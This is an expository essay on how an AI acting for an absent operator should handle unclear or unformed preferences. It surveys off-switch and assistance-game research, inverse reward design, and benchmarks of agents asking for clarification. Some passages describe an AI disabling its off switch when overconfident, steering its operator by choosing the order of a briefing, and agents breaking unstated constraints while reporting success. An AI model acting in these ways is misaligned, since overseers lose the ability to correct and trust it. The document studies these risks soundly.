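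The calculation in favour of signing leaves out the digital minds. Let q be the probability that Alice will eventually conclude that the contract wronged them, and H the size of the harm by her standards at that point. Signing is then worth 80 − qH. If H is 100, as bad as losing all her capacity, signing is still better as long as q is below 10%. If H is 1,000, q must be below 1%. She might also conclude that the minds had good lives and that the contract did them a great favour, which would raise the value of signing. Her AI has little basis for estimating q and H, because Alice hasn't yet formed the view they depend on.

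The approach is more useful for getting the AI to look for alternatives to signing or refusing. It could offer a one-year contract, pay in money, or lend the machines for work that involves no minds. It could also spend a quarter of her capacity on defences. If those worked perfectly, she would keep 75, only 5 less than under the contract, and she could still decide the question of digital minds in her own time. The AI would then only have to judge whether keeping that question open is worth 5 to her, which is much easier to guess, or to ask her, than whether digital minds matter.

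A rival who made the offer to exploit her indecision will turn down the substitutes, and the defences may take far more than a quarter of what she has. In that case her AI must either risk leaving her unable to act on her conclusions or risk doing something she will conclude was wrong.

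## Asking the operator, and acting cautiously while unsure

If Alice's AI cannot find an option that leaves the question of digital minds open, it can still ask her. It has to judge whether her answer would be worth interrupting her for before it knows what that answer is. Researchers have worked out how an AI could make that judgement when the operator knows what she wants, and the same calculations show how much changes when she doesn't.

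### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes helping someone as a game between a human and an AI. Both are scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The unknown part, written θ, might be how much she prefers one product to another. The AI starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

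The AI in such a game doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it notices that she craves coffee in the morning, it should bring her some, not start craving coffee itself. Because the players share a score, she has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either behavior.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as efficiently as she would alone, but acting that way can be a poor way to teach an AI what she wants. In an example from the same paper, a woman makes two office supplies, and then her AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.48, she slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.04. The AI concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.04 less,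 but an AI that expects to be taught will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 staples.

The inference works only if the AI knows what she would have made had her preferences been different. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies turn-taking games, treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games: what the AI learns from one action depends on the human's whole policy. This dependence makes the games hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues greatly simplified the problem by showing that an optimal pair of policies needs to consider only the state of the world and the AI's current beliefs about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then reduced the remaining computation by an exponential factor and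 dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the human still taught the AI, which did better for her as a result.

Teaching also depends on the human having nothing to gain by misleading the AI. If Alice and Bob shared an AI that ran their common defences, each might exaggerate how much protection they needed. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that serves several people and tries to maximise their combined payoff. In the paper's game, people reveal their preferences by choosing among options, so anyone who wants to mislead the AI has to take an option they like less. The paper explores how far this keeps people honest.

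All of this models hidden intentions. The formal definition of the game gives θ a fixed value, which the human observes before the first move. If θ stands for how much Alice cares about digital minds, she hasn't observed it, and it may not yet have a value.

### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest case, which has a single decision. An AI is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to its operator. It can act at once and bypass her, perhaps by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the AI off.

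Acting at once is worth the average value of the action, E[U]. If the AI defers to an operator who knows U, she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it otherwise, so deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)].

Deferring is at least as good as acting or stopping, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. An AI that only wants to serve its operator therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if it is fairly confident in its plan.

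Suppose Alice settled her view of contracts like this one long ago but never told her AI. The AI thinks signing has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Signing without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI asks, she will let it sign in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her answer therefore adds 4, and the AI should ask unless interrupting her reduces the value by more than that.

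The result depends on her decision following U. If lightning could trip the switch at random, the AI would gain nothing by leaving it exposed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

Most operators fall somewhere between the toddler and someone who knows U exactly. Let q be the probability that Alice judges the contract correctly, whether it is good or bad for her. When it is good, she allows it with probability q. When it is bad, she wrongly allows it with probability 1 − q. Deferring is then worth

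0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

This exceeds the 2 that the AI gets by acting alone only if q is above 0.6, which is also the AI's own confidence that signing is good. More generally, suppose the possible gain and loss are the same size, and the AI gives probability p (above one half) to the action being good. The same algebra shows that it should defer only if q is greater than p, meaning that it trusts the operator's judgement more than its own.

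### An operator who needs time

Now suppose Alice has never considered digital minds. Within the hour she has a 0.55 probability of reaching the right judgement, so asking her is worth 10 × 0.55 − 4 = 1.5, less than the AI would get by signing on its own. With a week to think, her probability rises to 0.8 and asking is worth 4. The AI should therefore wait if the delay reduces that value by less than 2, and otherwise act on its own guess.

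If the operator knows what she wants but the AI doesn't, asking her is enough, and the extra week would barely improve her answer. If she hasn't yet worked out what she wants, she needs time as well as the question, and competition makes it harder to give her that time.

Defining q is also harder in her case. She has no existing wish for her answer to match, so the "correct" answer has to be the one she would give after thinking well. This definition works if careful thought would lead her to the same conclusion by any reasonable route. If careful thought could lead her to either conclusion, depending on what she read first, no value of q describes how reliable she is.

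*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reaches a related result in a game where each player sees only part of the situation. If the AI observes everything the human observes, it has no incentive to defer to her. Alice left the competition, so her AI knows far more about it than she does. She still knows something the AI doesn't if she has a hidden wish, but if she has no view, she may have nothing to tell it yet, and an AI that defers only to gain information would have no reason to consult her. In the paper's analysis, simple fixes such as briefing the human more fully or showing the AI less can backfire.

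People may want the decision to be Alice's anyway, because they can value her authority over her own resources apart from how accurately she uses it. The off-switch calculation leaves that value out. An AI built on the calculation alone would treat her as a source of information and could stop consulting her when a better source appeared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of this danger. The human's decision is the only evidence about U in their game, but an AI with other sources might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

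### An AI with the wrong picture of its operator

The rule that the AI should defer when q exceeds p works well only if the AI's confidence is justified. Suppose it is 99% sure that signing is good and believes Alice judges such things correctly 95% of the time. It estimates that signing at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so it signs without asking. If its 99% comes from a mistaken model of her, it will sign when she would have stopped it.

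More evidence can make this worse. Under the Boltzmann model, every nervous refusal makes the AI more certain that Alice values flexibility. If she overcomes her nerves and tells it to sign something, it may treat the instruction as a random mistake. Because it never considered that nerves might explain her refusals, it is no longer uncertain enough to listen to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that an AI has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

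Designers could make the AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants, for instance by capping its confidence at 90%. In the symmetrical case, it would then defer to anyone it considered more than 90% reliable. But the AI would also do less good when it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with exaggerated uncertainty produced less value for its operator, and that the loss grew with the number of actions the AI had to choose from, which is very large for Alice's AI.

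Another possibility is to make the AI corrigible regardless of what the calculation recommends, which protects Alice against an overconfident AI. Corrigibility doesn't improve her judgement, though, and an AI that always accepts her first answer will accept it even when she answered in a hurry.

### Treating instructions as evidence

If Alice is unavailable, her AI still has the instructions she left. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a stated goal as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the kinds of situation she had in mind when she wrote it. The usual practice is to treat the goal as the definition of success.

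In their example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function wasn't designed to handle lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. A more careful robot would reason that she tested her reward function in a world without lava, where penalising lava would have led to the same behaviour as ignoring it. Her choice of reward function therefore doesn't show which she would prefer.

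They represent a reward function by a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain, such as how much grass a route crosses. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and M̃ the world she had in mind. The probability that w is what she truly wants is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to w before it saw her instructions. φ̃ lists the features of the behaviour that her instructions produce in the world she imagined, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β measures how skilled she is at writing reward functions. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential term for all the other instructions she could have written, so w doesn't score well merely because every behaviour looks good under it. In a world without lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is always zero, so her instructions give no evidence about the weight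 on lava, and the robot remains as unsure about it as it was at the start.

The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and looks for a route that does well even under the sampled function that scores it lowest. In the main experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. Even with a direct indicator for lava, the robot entered it when it treated the designer's weights as the exact reward. Treating the weights as evidence of what the designer wanted largely prevented this.

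The researchers also tried a version in which the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings for each patch of ground. The cautious robot again avoided the lava, which the designer had forgotten. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward function relied on a program that first sorted every patch into dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. Sorting the terrain also changed how the sensor data related to the behaviour the cautious robot was trying to explain, which made its inference harder. Alice's AI could make the literal robot's mistake if it filed the contract under "equipment rental" before considering what she would think of it.

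Alice's instruction "never make money by harming people" resembles the engineer's reward function. Suppose the AI thought it equally likely that she would and would not want the rule to protect digital minds. None existed when she wrote it, and she would have used the same words either way, so the probabilities stay at one half. If digital minds had already been common, her failure to mention them would have been informative. Suppose she would have named them nine times out of ten if she cared about them, and never if she didn't. Her silence would then reduce the probability that she cares from 50% to about 9%. An AI that drew the same inference from the instruction she actually wrote would be badly misled.

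Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if the true reward function is not among those the robot can represent. The researchers expected the next step to be using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

A subtler difficulty is that the cautious choice depends on which option the AI uses as its baseline. In the earlier contract example, refusing left Alice with 70 on average, and signing left her with 80, or with −20 if she came to think the contract had done 100 units of harm to digital minds. If the baseline is refusing, signing gains 10 under one possible set of values and loses 90 under the other, so the AI refuses to avoid the possible loss. If the baseline is signing, refusing loses 10 or gains 90, so the AI signs for the same reason.

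Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this in their own method and compared several reference points. Typical behaviour from training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. They expected the right choice to vary from case to case. Staying on familiar ground is an obvious reference point for a driver facing lava, but Alice's AI has no equivalent, because refusing to sign exposes her to attack and signing commits her for ever.

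### Asking a mentor

Another line of research concerns an AI that makes a long series of decisions, any of which could do irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, pointed out that most learning algorithms try everything and see what works. An agent can't learn this way if a single mistake may be permanent, since any untried action could turn out extremely well or disastrously. Their agent can instead ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the present situation.

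The agent's score in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and its total score is the product of these probabilities. Small risks accumulate, so an agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand decisions. Because a tiny average risk can still make catastrophe likely, Plaut and colleagues looked for an algorithm whose total added risk, compared with the mentor's, falls towards zero.

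They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the right action can vary independently across enough kinds of situation, an agent that rarely asks must guess in most of them. In the worst case, it will then almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

A guarantee becomes possible under two main assumptions. The mentor's way of deciding must be regular enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to pick up when nothing catastrophic is at stake. And an action that the mentor approved in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. They call this local generalisation. Writing x and x′ for two situations, it requires that using the mentor's action from x′ in x adds no more risk than

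L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. A doctor who knows how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, can usually treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way.

The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. Before taking an action the algorithm recommends, it looks for the nearest past case in which the mentor took the same action. If that case is close enough to the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to keep learning. As the number of decisions grows, both the added risk and the proportion of decisions on which the agent asks fall towards zero.

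That proportion can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows these factors for a million decisions. The full bounds include constants and other terms, so the figures only illustrate how the number of questions grows and do not predict the actual number.

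| Numbers describing each situation | Share of a million decisions, 2024 bound | Share of a million decisions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

Describing an estate during fast technological change would take far more than ten numbers. The guarantee is that an AI can eventually become self-sufficient, but under these bounds Alice could spend the whole period of competition answering questions.

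The 2025 paper also extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to performing nearly as well as the mentor. Its agent does this while asking the mentor less and less often, in a world where some steps are irreversible and nobody resets the world after a mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first formal proof that this is possible.

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. They assume the mentor answers whenever the agent asks and follows a fixed policy. If Alice's answer depends on how a briefing begins, she has no fixed policy for contracts of this kind. Even if her hurried answers were consistent, the AI would only learn to decide about as well as Alice does in a hurry. She could appoint a trusted friend as mentor to give herself time to deliberate, but then the AI would learn to match the friend.

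The assumption about similar situations is also demanding. The agent must be able to tell when a case is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of what makes two cases alike. A contract to rent out machines for weather forecasting may have the same price, length and customer as one for running digital minds. If the agent has seen the first contract and measures distance by those terms, it will treat the second as familiar and won't ask about it.

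### Questions that change the answer

So far, we have assumed that asking the operator a question reveals their preference without changing it. When the operator hasn't yet formed an intention, the question may help create the preference. An AI that ignores this can mistake a preference it persuaded the operator to adopt for one they already had.

Suppose Alice's AI can brief her in two ways. If it begins with the danger of attack, there is an 80% chance that she will come to value signing at +10 and a 20% chance that she will value it at −10. If it begins with the possible suffering of the digital minds, the chance of +10 is 30%. The AI will then do what she wants. By the standards she ends up with, the first briefing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the second 0.3 × 10 = 3, so an AI that tries to maximise E[max(U, 0)] will choose the first. Consulting her seems more valuable this way only because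 the AI has picked the briefing more likely to make her like the contract.

This couldn't happen if she already had a settled view and reported it accurately, since neither briefing would change what she thinks. If she is much more likely to want to sign under one briefing than the other, that is a warning that the briefing is influencing her or that she is answering carelessly. Her AI could look for such differences by predicting her responses to several versions of the briefing before it shows her any.

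It is less clear what the AI should do once it has found one. It can't judge the briefings by the view Alice held beforehand, because she had none. If it judges them by the view she holds afterwards, it has a reason to steer her. Before she withdrew, Alice could have chosen a rule for briefings, such as always giving the strongest case on each side in random order and keeping a record for her to review later. This would stop the AI from choosing the order that suited it, but the order would still affect her, and a different random order might lead her to a different conclusion.

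Waiting is vulnerable to the same problem. A week of thought might not improve her judgement, for example if a rival who wants the contract signed spends that week trying to persuade her.

### When stopping is not safe

In the off-switch game, the AI can always switch itself off without losing anything. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) makes a similar assumption for an agent that has no mentor. In each round, the agent can either follow a policy that works well in familiar situations or abstain and receive exactly 0. Following the policy can gain it at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit and can grow as the situation gets further from familiar ones.

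They showed that an agent which acts in the first round without considering how strange the situation is has an infinite expected loss in the worst case. Their algorithm acts only in a trusted region around what it knows and stops wherever it finds evidence of harm. If the situations all come from one fixed source, its average loss per round, compared with the best possible choices, falls towards zero.

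Caution stops working when every situation is equally unfamiliar. Suppose that acting in such situations is either always worth 1 or always disastrous, and the agent can't tell which. Trying once could be a disaster, but if the agent always abstains, it never learns what would have happened and may give up a gain in every round. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee good results in this case, and concluded that the agent should abstain every time.

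That advice depends on abstaining being safe, which it often isn't in a competition. Suppose that leaving the contract unsigned costs Alice 6 on average because of the danger of attack, and keep the other figures as they were. If she judges the contract correctly with probability q, asking her is now worth

0.6 × [10q − 6(1 − q)] + 0.4 × [−6q − 10(1 − q)] = 11.2q − 7.6.

| Choice | If stopping is worth 0 | If stopping is worth −6 |
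|---|---|---|
| Sign without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | −6 |
| Ask an operator who already knows | 6 | 3.6 |
| Ask Alice within the hour (q = 0.55) | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Ask Alice and wait a week (q = 0.8) | 4, less the cost of delay | 1.4, less the cost of delay |

Asking is still clearly the best choice if the operator already has an intention that the AI can't see. If Alice has to form a view first, she now needs to be right about 86% of the time, up from 60%, for asking her to be better than signing without her. Waiting a week for her answer would no longer be worthwhile, even if the delay itself did no harm. By this calculation, a rival could get her AI to stop consulting her just by making refusal dangerous, without influencing her at all.

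## What current AI agents do with unclear instructions

An AI must notice that it doesn't know what its operator wants before it can decide whether to ask, and current AI agents often fail to notice. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for instance by editing files or searching a database. When an instruction leaves something out, many agents guess and carry on, and the operator discovers the guess from the result.

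Most recent tests of how agents handle unclear instructions use the same design. Researchers take tasks that agents can usually complete, remove part of the instructions, and let the agent question a simulated user, typically another language model that has the missing instructions. They can then measure how often the agent asks and how much the answers help.

### Noticing that something is missing

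*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first titled "Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering") used 500 real reports of software problems. A language model shortened each report, dropping details such as code and error messages. Six models then received either the full or the shortened version and had to decide whether to ask anything. One set of instructions said only that they could ask if something was unclear. Another said that asking was critical to success.

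| Model | Incomplete reports on which it failed to ask: neutral wording | Same, strong encouragement | Complete reports on which it asked anyway: neutral wording | Same, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
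| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when encouraged to ask. Llama asked about nearly everything, including reports that were already complete. DeepSeek asked less when the instructions stressed asking. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4. So skill at the task doesn't guarantee that an agent will recognise when it lacks information.

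These figures count only questions in an agent's first three turns, but some gaps become visible only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks with three to five such gaps each, half in software and half in writing database queries. One request was to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how quick a stop had to be. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. On the software tasks, its questions covered 35% even with full access, and none of the four models tested reached 50%.

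An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so missing one meant failing the task. If an agent finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all four of a task's gaps about 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at a task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models solved 86–91% of the database tasks when they had complete information, and 5–39% when they had to work out what to ask. On software tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

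An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, which would exhaust its operator. To discourage this, the researchers combined recall R, the share of gaps the agent's questions covered, with precision P, the share of its questions that concerned a real gap:

score = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%, but nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. The researchers also trained a smaller model using this score as a reward. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other. Developers therefore seem able to improve an agent's judgement about when to ask, at least where there is a right answer to find.

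### Rules that nobody stated

The kind of information an agent lacks affects how it fails. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which data to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory and tools). Over 20,160 runs, they recorded separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it kept to the constraints.

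| What was unclear | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

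An agent with no clear goal usually fails to finish, so its operator can see that something went wrong. An agent that doesn't know the constraints finishes about as often as one that does, but breaks them along the way. The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design, because Huang and colleagues held agents to rules they hadn't been told. But the agents could have asked, for instance before opening protected files, and they rarely did when constraints were unclear.

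Alice's eventual view of digital minds might work like one of these unstated constraints. Her AI has a clear goal, to keep her safe and preserve her influence, and the contract serves that goal. The negotiation would not stall without her opinion, so an agent like the ones in this test could sign the contract and report success.

Good performance with clear instructions also didn't reliably predict good performance with unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna did best when the instructions were complete but came fourth and fifth out of five on average when something was unclear. The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked for clarification. In the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6% of unclear runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Someone choosing an AI to act for them would therefore need to test the whole system, not just the model.

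A vague phrase may be harder to notice than an omission. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks in several ways to create 285 incomplete versions. Vague references such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas agents sometimes noticed that they needed a detail when it was deleted altogether. Alice's instruction "never make money by harming people" presents the same difficulty, because it reads as complete and nothing in it signals that it is unsettled whether "people" includes digital minds.

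### How much a good answer helps

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, the models solved up to 74% more problems than they did with the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89% as well as it did when given full reports, while Llama 3.1 performed only 54% as well. Asking more questions did not reliably help. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they got similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models first explored the code, then asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked for technical details that an ordinary user wouldn't know.

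The gains were also large on the longer tasks. In one set, which Pu and colleagues chose because leading models could solve it, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task when the instructions were complete. When two pieces of information were missing, it solved 39% of the tasks if it couldn't ask questions and 81% if it could. GPT-5.2 improved from 40% to 77% in the same test. Agents of this generation could use good answers, but their main weakness was in asking for them.

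Huang and colleagues did not answer their agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked for clarification, they replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, clarification would have raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, 8 when the context was unclear and 3 when the constraints were unclear. The last figure is small mainly because agents seldom asked about constraints. All three figures are based on the assumption that the user could have supplied everything missing.

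An answer also helps less if it comes late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in the task instead of letting them ask for it. They did more than 6,000 runs on 84 incomplete tasks. The table covers the part of the experiment where timing had the clearest effect, and gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

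| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The researchers explained the decline with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, then

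V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t)).

When an agent pursues the wrong goal, nearly everything it does builds on the error, so an answer quickly loses value, but an agent that lacks a data source can do some useful work without it. Gulati and colleagues concluded that information arriving after the halfway point is worse than none, but their results don't always support this. On a set of programming tasks with missing constraints, agents that learned the constraints 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, while those that never learned them succeeded 56% of the time. Some of the groups were also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

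The bound treats every action as equally hard to undo, which makes it too generous for a case like Alice's. Her AI might spend 50 steps negotiating and one step signing. An answer just before the signature is nearly as useful as one on the first day, but an answer just after it is almost useless for that contract.

In another 300 sessions, the researchers let agents ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the missing information was the goal, most of these questions came too late to help much. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too often. That is hard to judge from the rate alone, because every task was missing something, though agents could fill some of the gaps themselves.

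### Answering every reading at once

An AI can sometimes handle an unclear request by listing the plausible readings, answering each one and letting the user pick, instead of asking or guessing. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small language model to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should write one database query that applies the budget to both kinds of film and another that applies it only to the thrillers.

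The training used reinforcement learning. For ambiguous requests, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model's list covered. For clear requests, the reward fell with every unnecessary answer, so a list of three answers that included the correct one earned only a third of the full reward. The model covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did, and human judges found that its interpretations explained the answers.

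This works well when answers take little effort to produce and the user can discard the ones she didn't want. Alice's AI could draft a reply to the contract under each reading of "people", but it can send only one. The method would be more useful while she was still writing her instructions, because seeing two readings might make her realise that she had to choose. It also covers only readings that somebody could think of. Saparina and Lapata limited their lists to five and suggest that asking the user may be better when there are more.

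### How often Claude asks in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how often agents ask real people for clarification, which benchmarks can't show. Across 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

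In a sample of occasions when Claude stopped, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to seek approval before an action in 11%. Users may never have considered the alternatives Claude offers, so some of these questions could be helping them decide what they want rather than state a preference they already had. The data can't distinguish between the two. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may not be stopping at the right moments.

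New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. This kind of supervision needs someone who is paying attention. Half of Claude's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and even the longest one in a thousand had only recently passed 45 minutes, whereas Alice may be away for years.

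The stakes were also low by comparison. Anthropic looked separately at nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A record like this can show that an AI asks more when its work is harder, but it is very weak evidence of how the AI would handle a permanent commitment that its operator had never considered.

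### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should handle unclear instructions. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It encourages clarifying questions in live conversation but discourages them when another program will read the output. For agents, it relies on an agreed scope of autonomy that defines what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

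The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution says that waiting for a person can slow down long tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices easy to see and reverse, and it recommends particular caution just before a destructive step. Where the constitution itself is unclear, Claude should use the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its text, its stated reasons and Anthropic's wider intentions. Dworkin gave judges similar advice for hard cases.

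Under OpenAI's approach, Alice's AI would have a clear reason to stop if she had excluded permanent contracts from its scope, but much less reason if the subject had never come up. Under Anthropic's approach, it would probably pause before signing even if she had said nothing. If it pauses, it still has the same hour to get an answer from Alice, who has no view on the question, and neither document can supply one.

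Written principles also leave models considerable room to differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, and compared the responses of twelve leading models. It found principles that contradicted each other, passages open to several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Violations of the written specification were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed strongly. Models from different companies also systematically favoured different values.

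The researchers propose using disagreement between models to find where a specification needs more work. The same disagreement also means that, if the rules don't settle a case and the operator has no view of her own, what her AI does may depend on which company built it. That would be an odd basis for deciding what happens to a fifth of Alice's computing capacity, and she might never learn that another AI would have chosen differently.

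### Users who have not made up their minds

Nearly all of these experiments concern hidden intentions, where someone already knows the right answer. Trinh and colleagues required this in their benchmark, rejecting any gap that lacked a "single unambiguous resolution". The requirement is sensible for a test graded by computer, but it excludes the cases where Christiano's plan is most vulnerable. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what an agent would do if its operator had no answer to give.

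These tests with simulated users don't show how agents act when an operator is undecided. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, if an agent asked about something that wasn't in the original report, the user replied that it didn't have the information. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the user told the agent to use its best judgement on anything outside the removed details. A real operator might give either answer because she hadn't made up her mind. But the researchers treated such questions as outside the test, so they didn't measure whether the agent then waited, chose something reversible or carried on.

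*When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying unformed intentions. It started from the observation that people often don't fully understand their own needs, so they may make a clearly worded request before they are ready for anyone to act on it. In the simulations, one language model played a user with a private profile and inner thoughts, while another tried to help with tasks such as renting a flat or finding a carer for an elderly relative. The researchers marked 0%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the profile's details as unknown. During each conversation, they tracked the user's satisfaction and whether the assistant's replies made the user's intention clearer.

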